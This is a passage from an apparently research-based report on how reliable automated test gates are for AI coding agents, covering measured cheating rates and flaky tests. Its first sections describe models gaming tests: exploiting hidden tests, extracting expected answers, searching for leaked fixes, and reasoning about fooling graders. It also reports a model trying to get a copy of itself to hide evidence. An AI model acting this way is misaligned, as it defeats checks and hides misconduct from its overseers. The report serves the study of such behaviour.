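METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found a more extreme case in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

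METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). METR does not consider any of these measurements robust.

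METR published no cheating rate for the model, so its results don't give a value for *q*. But discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which means METR had detected cheating in every attempt at them. An average over the whole test would not have shown this. A gate on similarly long tasks would face a much higher *c* than the same gate on routine fixes.

### Looking for answers that cannot leak

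The study by Gui measures attempts to cheat separately from successful cheating. Gui chose 20 tasks from the large open-source projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM that models solved on some tries and failed on others. Each model tried each task three times. The agents could read the repository but not change it. They had no network access, and Gui had removed all later commits, so there was no existing solution for them to find.

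Nearly every model looked for an existing solution anyway. Agents searched other branches for later commits, read git's internal storage for deleted ones, and scanned the whole disk for a newer copy of the source code or the hidden tests. No model tried this on two of the easier tasks. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that the task looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the repository. It searched the history, the network and the package caches before settling for its own plan.

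Since *w* was zero by design, this behaviour would have added nothing to *c* in that environment. The study can't provide a value for *q* either, because it pools the three runs for each task. Its definition is rather broad. It puts listing the contents of system directories in the most severe category, although an engineer might do that for ordinary reasons. Gui makes an exception for package searches in a task about a broken build, where they are part of the job.

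Claude Opus 4.8 made no attempts to cheat in 60 runs apart from those package searches. If the runs are independent, the upper limit on its rate is just under 5%. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem users reported in earlier ones. Yet in Cursor's audit, the same model looked up the known fix in most of its runs. In that audit, the agent had web access and could edit files, and the fixes were public. How often a model cheats apparently depends heavily on its environment.

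### Studies that count successes

ImpossibleBench, the 2025 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, comes closest to measuring *c* directly, because an agent can pass its contradictory tests only by cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate of 54% on the altered SWE-bench tasks is therefore also its false acceptance rate there. That rate may not hold for newer agents or ordinary tasks, because GPT-5 is well over a year old and an agent can pass ordinary tasks without cheating.

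A more recent estimate comes from hacking challenges, where an agent must produce a secret string to prove that it broke into a system. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks and audited every attempt. Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, 26.1% by solving the task honestly and 15.4% by cheating. If every attempt without an honest solution counts as defective, *c* was 15.4 / 73.9, or about 21%. In many of those cheats, the model found a published solution, which is easier for a well-known challenge than for a company's private bug.

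| Measurement | What it counts | Instructions to the agent | Main reason it differs from *c* on ordinary coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Runs with cheating | Ordinary task requests | Includes misconduct unrelated to tests |
| Transluce | Sessions with severe misconduct | Whatever the users asked for | Many sessions had no check to evade |
| METR | Detected cheating attempts | Solve the task within its rules | No published rate |
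| Gui | Attempts that cannot succeed | Plan a fix without editing files | No defective code can pass this way |
| Kouremetis | Attempts and passes | Three prompts, from no warning to a detailed ban | Hacking challenges, not code changes |
| Zhong and colleagues | Passes by cheating | Solve tasks whose tests contradict the description | Honest work cannot pass |

### Is training removing the behaviour?

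The newest models do well in Gray Swan's table, which suggests that developers have learned to train models not to cheat. Anthropic's score fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although a Flash model may not be a fair comparison. METR could barely measure an OpenAI model in June, and OpenAI's scores were about 1% in November, though on a different test. Earlier in the year, Thaman (2026) found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models and reported that they varied sharply with the style of post-training, so training can presumably reduce cheating as well as cause it.

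Cursor found that reward hacking was far more common in newer models than in older ones, except among the GPT models.

Falling scores could also reflect models' growing attention to the grader. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI argued in a July 2026 paper that visible misconduct can fall while this attention grows. METR found the open misconduct of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct.

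*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) is a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. It reports that exploits now involve more steps, and more complex ones, and that models reason explicitly about fooling the grader. It also cites Thaman's finding that 72% of hacking episodes came with a written rationale. This helps anyone who monitors a model's reasoning, as long as future models keep writing such rationales.

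The two explanations predict different behavior on a check that was absent from training. Suppose a company's test runner trusts a settings file in the repository, and no training environment had this weakness. If training has removed the inclination to cheat, a model that rarely cheats on benchmarks should mostly leave the file alone, whether or not it expects anyone to read its code. If training has instead taught the model which cheats get caught, it should cheat more on this check than on familiar ones, especially when nobody seems to be watching.

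A team could test this by giving an agent the same tasks with the same weakness under two prompts. The agent would be told in the first prompt that every change will be reviewed, and in the second that only the tests decide. More cheating under the second prompt would be evidence that the agent adapts to oversight. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because the agent might suspect a hidden observer in both cases.

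In Kouremetis's prompt experiment, the strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test infrastructure, and four models cheated more than before. Training may work better than a prompt, but the experiment hints that banning known cheats can leave less familiar ones, which matter when an agent faces an unfamiliar gate.

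The falling scores probably reflect less cheating of the kinds that developers test for, but they are weak evidence about how agents will behave with a new kind of gate. A team that wrongly assumes the agent will probe its gate wastes some effort on checks, which is a less serious mistake than merging defective code because it assumed the agent wouldn't.

### From a benchmark to a company's repository

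If the tracker's rates hold, a company that receives 1,000 submissions from an agent should expect about 8 cheating attempts at a rate of 0.8% and about 41 at 4.1%. Across the confidence interval for Opus 5.5, the expected number ranges from 12 to 78.

Under the earlier assumptions, half of the submissions are defective, sound code passes 95% of the time, and the tests miss 1% of defects. In the worst case for the gate, every cheat accompanies defective code and makes it pass.

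| Cheating rate *q* | Expected attempts in 1,000 | Worst-case *c* | Passes that are sound, if every cheat works | Passes that are sound, if none works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8 | 1.6% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| 4.1% | 41 | 8.2% | 91.2% | 99.0% |
| 7.8% | 78 | 15.6% | 85.2% | 99.0% |

Attempts and successes need separate counts, as the last column shows. A well-protected gate can receive 78 attempts and accept no more defective code than it would have with none.

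The larger uncertainty is whether the company's agents will cheat at the benchmark's rate. That rate can vary greatly with task difficulty, as METR's long tasks and Gui's easy ones suggest. Agents may try to cheat less often in a repository full of small, well-described bugs than in Gray Swan's scenarios, and much more often in one with vague requests and broken tests.

Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Many companies effectively have the same rule for merging code, and some state it in the instruction file their agents read.

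The code already in a repository can also affect how often agents cheat. Cheating can spread between agents through shared solutions. Vaid found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% still did after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. The same model may therefore cheat more often in a codebase where past agents got away with skipping tests than in a clean one. Attempts would also come in clusters, so 1,000 submissions might contain none or a great many, and the average would describe neither case well.

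The company can measure its own agent's cheating rate by auditing a random sample of submissions. Finding no cheating in 50 submissions would be weak evidence, because an agent that cheats 5% of the time would produce 50 clean submissions about 8% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.8%, the company would have to audit 373 independent submissions and find no cheating, assuming the auditor never misses a cheat. If the auditor misses half, roughly as the monitors of Zhong and colleagues did on SWE-bench tasks, the company would need about 750.

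## Flaky test suites

A verdict can be wrong even when nobody cheats, because an uncompromised grader can run the intended tests twice on the same code and get a pass the first time and a failure the second.

In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) call a test flaky if it passes at least once and fails at least once in *n* runs on the same code under the same conditions. They count a crash or a timeout as a failure.

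Whether a test is labelled flaky depends on how often it is run. A test that fails in 1% of its runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30 runs and a 99.3% chance in 500. Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* that flakiness isn't a fixed property of a test, because any test would eventually fail with enough runs, if only through a rare processor fault. It is usually more useful to ask how often a test fails on correct code in a particular environment than whether it is flaky.

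### Drift, random programs and inconsistent agents

Drift also changes a test's result on unchanged code, but the change lasts. A test that reads a web page may pass every time until someone takes the page down, and then fail every time. Because reruns after that give the same result, only a comparison with an older record or another machine reveals the change.

Sometimes the candidate program itself behaves randomly. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes this problem for software built on language models, which can give different answers to the same question. A test of such a program meets the definition of flaky, but the remedy depends on the requirements. If several answers are acceptable, the test is too strict and should check a property they all share. If only one is acceptable, the program has an intermittent bug, and loosening the test would hide it.

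Variation in the agent that writes the code is separate from test flakiness, because each attempt produces a new candidate. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two agent programs on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per configuration. They first used each model's recommended temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next word, then repeated everything at temperature zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Temperature zero did not remove the spread, since rounding and the way the hardware groups requests still vary.

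Small differences between runs can decide whether an attempt succeeds. On one Django task, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

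Variation between an agent's runs affects leaderboard comparisons, but not a merge gate that judges one finished patch. At the median spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, it takes about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a two-point difference, and 36 to detect a one-point difference. The models they tested are much weaker than current ones, so the spread may be different today.

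The word "flaky" can describe an agent's results as well as a test suite. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the same agent worked through 32 scenarios five times. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, which *AgentLens* calls flaky. The label describes how consistently the agent solves the scenarios and doesn't show that the checks give different verdicts on the same code.

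### What makes a test flaky

*An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, by Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014), is the founding study of the subject. They searched the history of Apache Software Foundation projects for changes that fixed flaky tests, examined 201 such changes from 51 projects, and identified the cause in 161. Three causes accounted for more than three quarters of those 161.

The most common cause, with 74 cases, was failing to wait properly for asynchronous work, which continues in the background while the program moves on. A test in HBase, a database, started a server, paused for two seconds and then checked that the server was online. If the server took longer to respond, the test failed. The developers replaced the pause with a command that waits until the server answers, and gave the whole test a limit of three minutes. Another 20 repairs only lengthened a pause or added one,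 and none of them fully removed the flakiness, because a slow enough machine can take longer than any fixed pause.

Concurrency caused 32 cases, in which threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) interfered with one another. In Hive, a data warehouse system, one thread looped over a set of configuration values that other threads could change. If one did so during the loop, the program raised an error. This fault in the program made several tests fail intermittently.

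Another 19 cases came from test order and shared state. One Hadoop test wrote a file that other tests read, so the suite passed only if that test ran first. The test runner, JUnit, doesn't guarantee any order. Upgrading from Java 6 to Java 7 changed the order in which JUnit found tests, which can make a suite like this fail even though its code hasn't changed.

The remaining causes are easier to describe:

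- **Randomness.** One test failed only when a randomly generated byte was exactly 0, which should happen about once in 256 runs.
- **Time.** A test that works with dates can fail if midnight passes while it is running.
- **Network.** A test of the city of Bratislava's website, in the collection of Gültekin and colleagues, opened the live site and failed because the server was temporarily unavailable.
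- **Limited processor or memory.** One test that a model wrote for SAP HANA, a commercial database, tried to reserve a huge amount of memory. Berndt and colleagues had to cap the resources of each test, because tests like this could bring down the whole server.

The mix of causes depends on the software. Network trouble accounts for only 10 of the 161 Apache cases, but it accounts for 23 of the 36 cases with a known cause in Gültekin and colleagues' collection of browser-based tests for web applications.

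### Unlucky failures and lucky passes

A correct patch can fail because an unrelated test fails intermittently. In the follow-up study of Go tasks by Ding and colleagues, this happened to the reference solution, a fix known to be correct, for a task from Teleport, a tool for remote access to servers. In one of three runs, it crashed in the part of the program that sends regular status signals, and none of the required tests passed. Two AI-written patches that the official evaluation had accepted each had the same crash in one run. Since the crash also affected the reference solution, the patches probably did not cause it.

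The opposite error, accepting a faulty patch, requires a bug that appears only sometimes. Suppose an agent's patch makes two threads interfere, as in Hive, and a test exposes the problem in one run out of ten. A gate that runs the test once will accept the patch 90% of the time, even though the test covers the right behaviour and its assertion is correct. These passes count towards the slip-through rate *a* in the earlier formula. The rejected Python patch that passed one run in nine may be an example, though nobody has established whether the patch or the test was at fault.

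Developers often ignore flaky tests, which can make this second error more common. Luo and colleagues found that 38 of 161 repairs changed the program as well as the test, and that 94% of those 38 fixed a real bug, so the intermittent failure was a sign of a bug in roughly one case in five. That share may be different for flaky tests that nobody repaired. Google (2016) said it had no accurate count of how often its flaky tests masked real bugs.

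### How small failure rates add up

A failure rate that looks negligible for one test can cripple a large suite. Developers call a run red if any required test fails. If a suite has *n* tests, and each one fails on correct code with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(red run on correct code) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If code must pass every test to be accepted, a suite of 1,000 tests that each independently fail spuriously 0.1% of the time would reject about 63% of correct candidates (1 − 0.999^1000).

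| Spurious failure rate per test | 52 tests (the SWE-bench median) | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 41% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

For a suite of 1,000 tests to fail spuriously in only 5% of runs, each test could fail spuriously only about once in 19,500 runs. Rerunning a test a few hundred times could not confirm a rate that low.

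Real failures are correlated. If the 1,000 tests form 100 groups of ten, and each group fails together whenever its shared server is slow, the same 0.1% rate per test makes only 9.5% of runs red. Failures also tend to concentrate in a few bad tests. If ten tests each fail spuriously 10% of the time and the other 990 never do, the average is still 0.1% and about 65% of runs are red. But this suite is much easier to repair, because a team has to find and fix only ten tests.

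Flakiness also gives cheating an advantage, because candidates that compromise the gate don't depend on the test results and so aren't blocked by flaky failures. In the earlier example, with a 5% compromise rate and half of the candidates defective, 94.1% of passes were sound. If flaky tests cut the pass rate of sound candidates from 95% to 37%, and the slip-through rate falls in proportion, that share drops to about 87%. In a training run, sound code would be rewarded 37% of the time, while a reliable bypass would be rewarded every time.

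Google published some of the first figures on flaky tests in a very large codebase. Luo and colleagues obtained numbers from the company showing that its test system recorded 1.6 million failures on an average day, 4.56% of them caused by flaky tests. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) cites Google's 2016 figures that 16% of tests showed some flakiness and 84% of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. The 4.56% and the 84% are probably compatible, because a test that has found a real bug keeps failing until someone fixes the bug but changes from pass to fail only once. Google also found that about 63,000 of its 4.2 million tests (1.5%) had a flaky run in a single week. This share is presumably lower than the 16% because many flaky tests get through a week without failing.

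SAP uses 500 hours of computing time a day to rerun tests because of flaky failures, according to a company report that Gültekin and colleagues cite. That figure covers only the checks before changes enter SAP HANA's main branch.

### Tests that agents write

Coding agents now write many of the tests later used to decide whether to accept other code. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai et al., 2026) compared 179,732 test files from agents' pull requests with 24,941 from humans'. It searched the Python code for patterns that often lead to flakiness, such as fixed pauses, random numbers, the current time, and reading or writing files. The "candidate rate" was 0.435 for agents' files and 0.301 for humans'. Agents used random values and read or wrote files more often, while humans used slightly more fixed pauses.

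These rates measure risky code and don't show how often tests fail. Opening a file, for example, is often harmless. Jhanglani and colleagues planned to run 1,000 of the suspicious tests from each group 100 times, but they report no results. The two sets of files also may not be comparable. The analysis tool recognised assertions in about 16% of the agents' files and 7% of the humans', partly because it couldn't interpret a common style of Python test. The gap in risky code is a reason to check agents' tests for flakiness, but it's weak evidence that they are flakier than humans' tests.

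Berndt and colleagues asked two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, to extend the test suites of four databases, and ran each test 30 times. The table shows how many tests were flaky among all the existing tests and among the generated tests that passed.

| Database | Existing tests | GPT-4o's tests | Mistral Large's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | 13 of 19,947 (0.07%) | 5 of 1,678 (0.30%) | 6 of 1,773 (0.34%) |
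| MySQL | 13 of 2,127 (0.61%) | 1 of 550 (0.18%) | 4 of 560 (0.71%) |
| SQLite | 0 of 388,282 | 4 of 126,774 (0.003%) | 6 of 52,276 (0.01%) |
| DuckDB | 0 of 236,185 | 42 of 57,591 (0.07%) | 47 of 100,794 (0.05%) |

The generated tests were flakier in most of these comparisons, but their rates of flakiness were low, and several comparisons included only a few tests. Thirty runs would also miss many tests that fail rarely. The main cause, in 63% of the flaky generated tests, was that they expected database rows in a particular order without asking for it in the query. A database may otherwise return rows in any order.

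The models also copied flakiness from the examples they saw. Berndt and colleagues gave the existing C++ tests an assertion that failed on a simulated coin toss, then asked the models to write more tests. The models included the coin toss in about two thirds of the new SAP HANA tests and half of the new MySQL tests. A team should repair its flaky tests before it asks a model to extend the suite. Current agents may be better at spotting such an obvious flaw, but they also learn a project's conventions from its existing code.

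### Why reading the tests is not enough

A model that could recognise flaky tests by reading them would save a lot of computing time. Gültekin and colleagues found that much of the apparent success of published detectors came from how their developers had trained and tested them. Those detectors had F1 scores of up to 0.98. F1 combines the share of flaky tests that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and 1 is perfect.

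One problem was that many of the stable tests were repaired versions of flaky tests in the same dataset, so a detector could learn to recognise the repair. Another was that tests from the same project appeared in both the training and the evaluation data. Gültekin and colleagues replaced the stable examples with tests that had given consistent results in 500 runs, and evaluated the detectors only on projects they had not seen in training. Two rebuilt detectors then scored 0.035 and 0.070, compared with 0.054 for labelling every test flaky.

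The same detectors scored 0.97 and 0.98 on a curated dataset of flaky tests whose causes tend to be visible in the code. Reading the code can therefore reveal some causes of flakiness, such as a fixed pause, but it's a poor way to certify that a whole suite is stable. General-purpose language models are also inconsistent. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) found that up to 25% of a model's labels changed when it was asked the same questions again.

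Logs help explain why a test is flaky, but they are often not enough. Gültekin and colleagues searched more than 450,000 automated runs of open-source projects for end-to-end tests, which operate a whole application as a user would. They found 86 tests that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code. One of the researchers read the code and logs for each test and could explain 36 of them (42%). The other 50 would have needed more evidence from the running system. The researcher marked cases as unknown rather than guess, so a more persistent investigator might have explained more.

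In one of the explained cases, a test for a cryptocurrency exchange failed 44 times and passed three times on the same code. The test was waiting for price data that usually arrived too late. A reader couldn't tell this from the test code, because it doesn't show how fast the price feed is.

### Rerunning the Darwin Gödel Machine's verdicts

How much flaky tests matter for decisions about AI agents depends on how many verdicts change and how close the decisions are. Ding and colleagues examined both in their second study, which used the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding agent. Each entry is the verdict on one agent version's patch for one task. They reran 1,929 of the 6,006 entries, covering 15 of the best or most thoroughly tested versions.

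They graded every patch six times in fresh containers without network access, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one, to see whether limited processing power would change the verdicts. They then checked the choice of the best version, which had resolved 100 of 200 tasks, compared with 87 for the runner-up. They also checked the ranking of the full system above two reduced variants, whose best versions had resolved 23 of 59 tasks and 14 of 60.

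Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave mixed results with four processors, and both belonged to the same task from Sphinx, a documentation tool. They were also the only two whose majority verdict changed on the resource-starved machine. If the evaluations are independent, the upper limit on the rate of instability is 0.33%.

Drift was more common. In 23 evaluations, or 1.19%, all six new runs agreed with one another and contradicted the archive:

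- Seven changed because of the benchmark revision that removed a required test, as described earlier.
- Nine came from two Sphinx tasks whose tests fetch a web address. The original runs had network access and the reruns did not.
- Seven came from one Django task, and their cause is unknown. The archive recorded failures, but the patches passed all 42 reruns.

When a member of the team repeated the whole experiment on a second machine, the Django patches failed all 42 runs, with database errors like those in the archive. They had passed every run on the first machine, so more reruns there would not have revealed the disagreement.

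Rebuilding the containers changed another 16 majority verdicts, or 0.83%. In eight of them, patches that had always failed now always passed. The new containers had a different version of pytest, but Ding and colleagues did not establish that this was the reason.

None of this changed either decision. At most, the unstable evaluations narrowed the best version's lead from 13 tasks to 12, and applying all the drift at once did not change the winner or the ranking. At this rate of instability, a 500-task benchmark would have about one unstable verdict every two runs. By comparison, the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of the same agent amounts to 11 to 30 tasks. But the reruns cover only three Python projects, and other software may be much flakier.

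The result is weak evidence about close decisions, because neither of these was close. At least 13 verdicts would have had to change in the runner-up's favour for it to tie, and Ding and colleagues knew the margins before they began. With a lead of one task, a single changed verdict could produce a tie. Comparing two versions on 200 tasks each takes 400 verdicts, about five of which would drift at the observed rate. Here the gains and losses from drift cancelled out within the score of each of the top two versions, but this isn't guaranteed. Only seven changed verdicts could have altered the ranking of the variants. The ranking stayed the same despite 23 drifting verdicts, partly because none of them affected the second-placed variant.

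The study also leaves out the many smaller choices the agent made along the way. According to the released code, a new version first had to do well enough on ten tasks, where one wrong verdict moves the score by ten percentage points. The archive doesn't contain enough consistent information to reconstruct those choices. If one of them had gone the other way, the agent might have built its later versions on a different ancestor, and rerunning the existing patches can't show what those versions would have scored.

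## Repeated runs

If the same code can pass one run and fail the next, the tests can be run again, but how much that helps depends on what the gate does when the runs disagree. The most common policy is to accept the code if any run passes, which lets more defective code through than a single run would.

### Three ways to combine the runs

Suppose a sound candidate passes one run with probability *p* and a defective one with probability *q*, and that the runs are independent. A gate that runs the suite *k* times can accept the candidate if any run passes, only if all runs pass, or if more than half of them do. Writing *x* for *p* or *q*, the chances of acceptance are:

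- any pass: 1 − (1 − *x*)^*k*, which is one minus the chance that every run fails
- all pass: *x*^*k*
- majority: the sum of C(*k*, *i*) *x*^*i* (1 − *x*)^(*k* − *i*) for every *i* above *k*/2, where C(*k*, *i*) counts the ways to choose which *i* runs pass

With five runs, the majority formula becomes 10*x*³(1 − *x*)² + 5*x*⁴(1 − *x*) + *x*⁵. The table gives all three results for *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.10. The last two columns are for a gate that stops as soon as further runs can't change the outcome.

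| Rule | Sound candidates accepted | Defective candidates accepted | Passes that are sound, if half of candidates are defective | Average runs, sound | Average runs, defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 95% | 10% | 90.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Any of five | more than 99.9% | 41% | 70.9% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| All of five | 77% | 0.001% | more than 99.9% | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Majority of five | 99.9% | 0.9% | 99.2% | 3.2 | 3.3 |

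The majority rule looks best here only because *p* is above one half and *q* is below it. Voting favors whichever result is more common. A test exposes the intermittent bug from the last section in one run out of ten, so *q* is 0.9, and a majority of five raises the chance of accepting code with that bug from 90% to 99%. Requiring every run to pass catches such bugs, but it takes 29 runs to bring the chance of acceptance below 5%. A sound candidate with *p* = 0.95 would pass all 29 runs only 23% of the time, compared with 97% for one with *p* = 0.999. A team therefore has to clean up its flaky tests before it can use repeated runs to find intermittent bugs.

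Voting on whole suites also fails when the suite is large. If each of 1,000 tests fails spuriously once in a thousand runs, a sound candidate passes the whole suite in only 37% of runs, and passes at least three runs out of five just 27% of the time. Voting test by test solves this, because the candidate would fail any given test in most of the five runs only about once in 100 million votes.

Retrying each test separately until it passes lets through even more defective code than rerunning the whole suite until every test passes in the same run. Suppose two tests each catch a bug half the time, independently. The defective candidate passes both tests in a single run 25% of the time. Over five runs, it has a 76% chance of passing both tests in the same run at least once, and a 94% chance of passing each test at least once.

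### Rerunning until the suite is green

Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, describe rerunning failed tests and accepting one pass as the most common way to reduce the impact of flaky failures. The practice appeals to developers because sound candidates need hardly any extra runs and almost never fail. Developers notice this benefit immediately, but the 41% in the table is much harder to notice.

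The test system for Chromium, the large open-source browser project behind Google Chrome, reruns a failed test up to five times, according to Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and doesn't block the build. With up to six runs in total, a defect with *q* = 0.10 would avoid blocking the build 47% of the time.

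Some of those ignored failures are real. One practitioner interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* described intermittent failures that came from memory problems in the product and appeared on customers' premises. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023) notes that some test frameworks discourage using their own rerun option.

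A coding agent can apply the any-pass rule, even if the team has not adopted it, by resubmitting a patch until it passes. If the gate runs the suite once per submission and the agent may submit the same patch five times in all, a defective patch again has a 41% chance of passing. Without a limit on resubmissions, any patch with *q* above zero eventually passes. The agent may do this without intending to cheat, since "get the build to pass" is a normal instruction and rerunning the build is a normal way to follow it.

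Resubmission also weakens stricter rules. Ten submissions to a majority-of-five gate raise the false acceptance rate from 0.9% to 8.2%. The gate should therefore pool all runs of the same candidate, however many times the agent submits it. Adding a blank line changes a candidate's hash, so a limit on submissions per task is safer than relying on hashes to identify candidates. The limit also reduces what the agent can learn about hidden tests from the verdicts.

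*SWE-Prometheus* (2026), a benchmark of improvements to real repositories, sensibly allows retries after infrastructure failures, such as a container that didn't start or a verifier that crashed, but not for a valid patch that turned out to be wrong. It archives the original record and states a reason for preferring the later run. The policy's weak point is deciding what counts as an infrastructure failure. Candidate code that can crash the verifier can trigger a retry, so failures should be classified using evidence that the code can't influence.

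### How many runs are enough

The earlier upper limit for 59 patches without a rejection has a general form. If a test passes *n* runs in a row on correct code, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is good once *n* exceeds about 30.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that a test failing 5% of runs has such a record | Chance that a test failing 1% of runs has such a record |
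|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% | 97% |
| 8 | 31% | 66% | 92% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 90% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | less than 0.01% | 4.9% |

Most tests aren't flaky, so few of those that pass ten runs will have a failure rate anywhere near the 26% limit. But many flaky tests fail very rarely. Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, ran the test suite of Qiskit, a quantum computing library, 10,000 times for each of 23 releases, which took about 70 processor-years. Of 27,026 tests, they found 62 that were flaky, and the median failure rate of those 62 was 0.09%. A test that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs, and one that fails once in 10,000 has the same chance in 1,000 runs.

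Rerunning tests that many times for every change is impractical. Kim and colleagues suggest a few reruns per change, more each night, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness.

Certifying each of 1,000 tests to the necessary standard would take many thousands of runs, but a gate's operator can often avoid this by measuring the suite as a whole. If the suite passes 59 times in a row on the reference solution, its combined rate of spurious failure is below 5% at 95% confidence, however many tests it contains. This estimates how often the gate will wrongly reject that solution, but doesn't identify which tests are flaky.

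### Stopping early

A fixed number of runs wastes effort on clear cases. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, stops once the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the candidate. After each run, the gate updates a ratio: the probability of the results so far if the candidate is sound, divided by their probability if it is defective.

With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.10, each pass multiplies this ratio by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, and each failure divides it by 0.90/0.05 = 18. If the team tolerates a 1% chance of each kind of error, Wald's limits are 99 and 1/99. The gate accepts when the ratio reaches 99, rejects when it falls to 1/99, and otherwise runs the suite again. If the first two runs fail, the ratio drops to 1/324 and the gate rejects. If the first two runs pass, the ratio is only about 90, so the gate accepts only after a third pass.

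Wald's rule takes about 3.3 runs on average for a sound candidate and 2.5 for a defective one. It accepts about 0.1% of defective candidates and rejects about 0.3% of sound ones. Rerunning until the suite passes also stops early, but only on a pass, and it ignores the failures that Wald's rule counts.

Sequential testing saves more runs when the two cases are hard to tell apart. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies it to AI agents whose results vary from run to run, with an example that distinguishes a 90% success rate from an 80% one. A fixed test needs about 109 runs. Bhardwaj gives the sequential test's average as 52 runs if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The 34 appears to be a mistake, because Wald's formula with the same settings gives about 54 in both cases, which is still roughly half the fixed number.

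*AgentAssay* also adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that support neither a pass nor a fail. If an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time, 45 successes in 50 runs are inconclusive at 95% confidence, while 180 in 200 are a pass. A merge gate with a limit on runs could send candidates with this verdict to a person.

The method needs values for *p* and *q*. A team can estimate *p* by rerunning a reference solution, but *q* varies by defect and is mostly a guess. Wald's limits set for *q* = 0.10 give no protection against a bug that appears in one run in ten.

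### When reruns repeat the same conditions

The figures so far assume that each run is independent. If all five runs instead shared every cause of passing or failing, they would all give the same result, and every rule in the first table would have the single-run figures of 95% and 10%. Real reruns fall between these two cases.

One test in cvbase, a Python library, sleeps for a second and then checks that a timer is within 10 milliseconds of the correct value. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, ran it 100 times on an idle machine, and it passed every time. By the formula above, its failure rate should be below 3%. When they put the machine under heavy load, the test failed 6 of 100 runs. The 3% limit was correct for an idle machine, but it may not apply to a grader that runs many jobs at once, since its machine is seldom idle.

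Running tests under load doesn't always expose more flakiness, though. Leal and colleagues took 137 tests that an earlier study had found to be flaky and ran each 100 times on their own hardware. Plain reruns exposed 35.8% of them and runs under load exposed 37.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the flakiness that reappeared came from network access and randomness, which extra load doesn't affect much.

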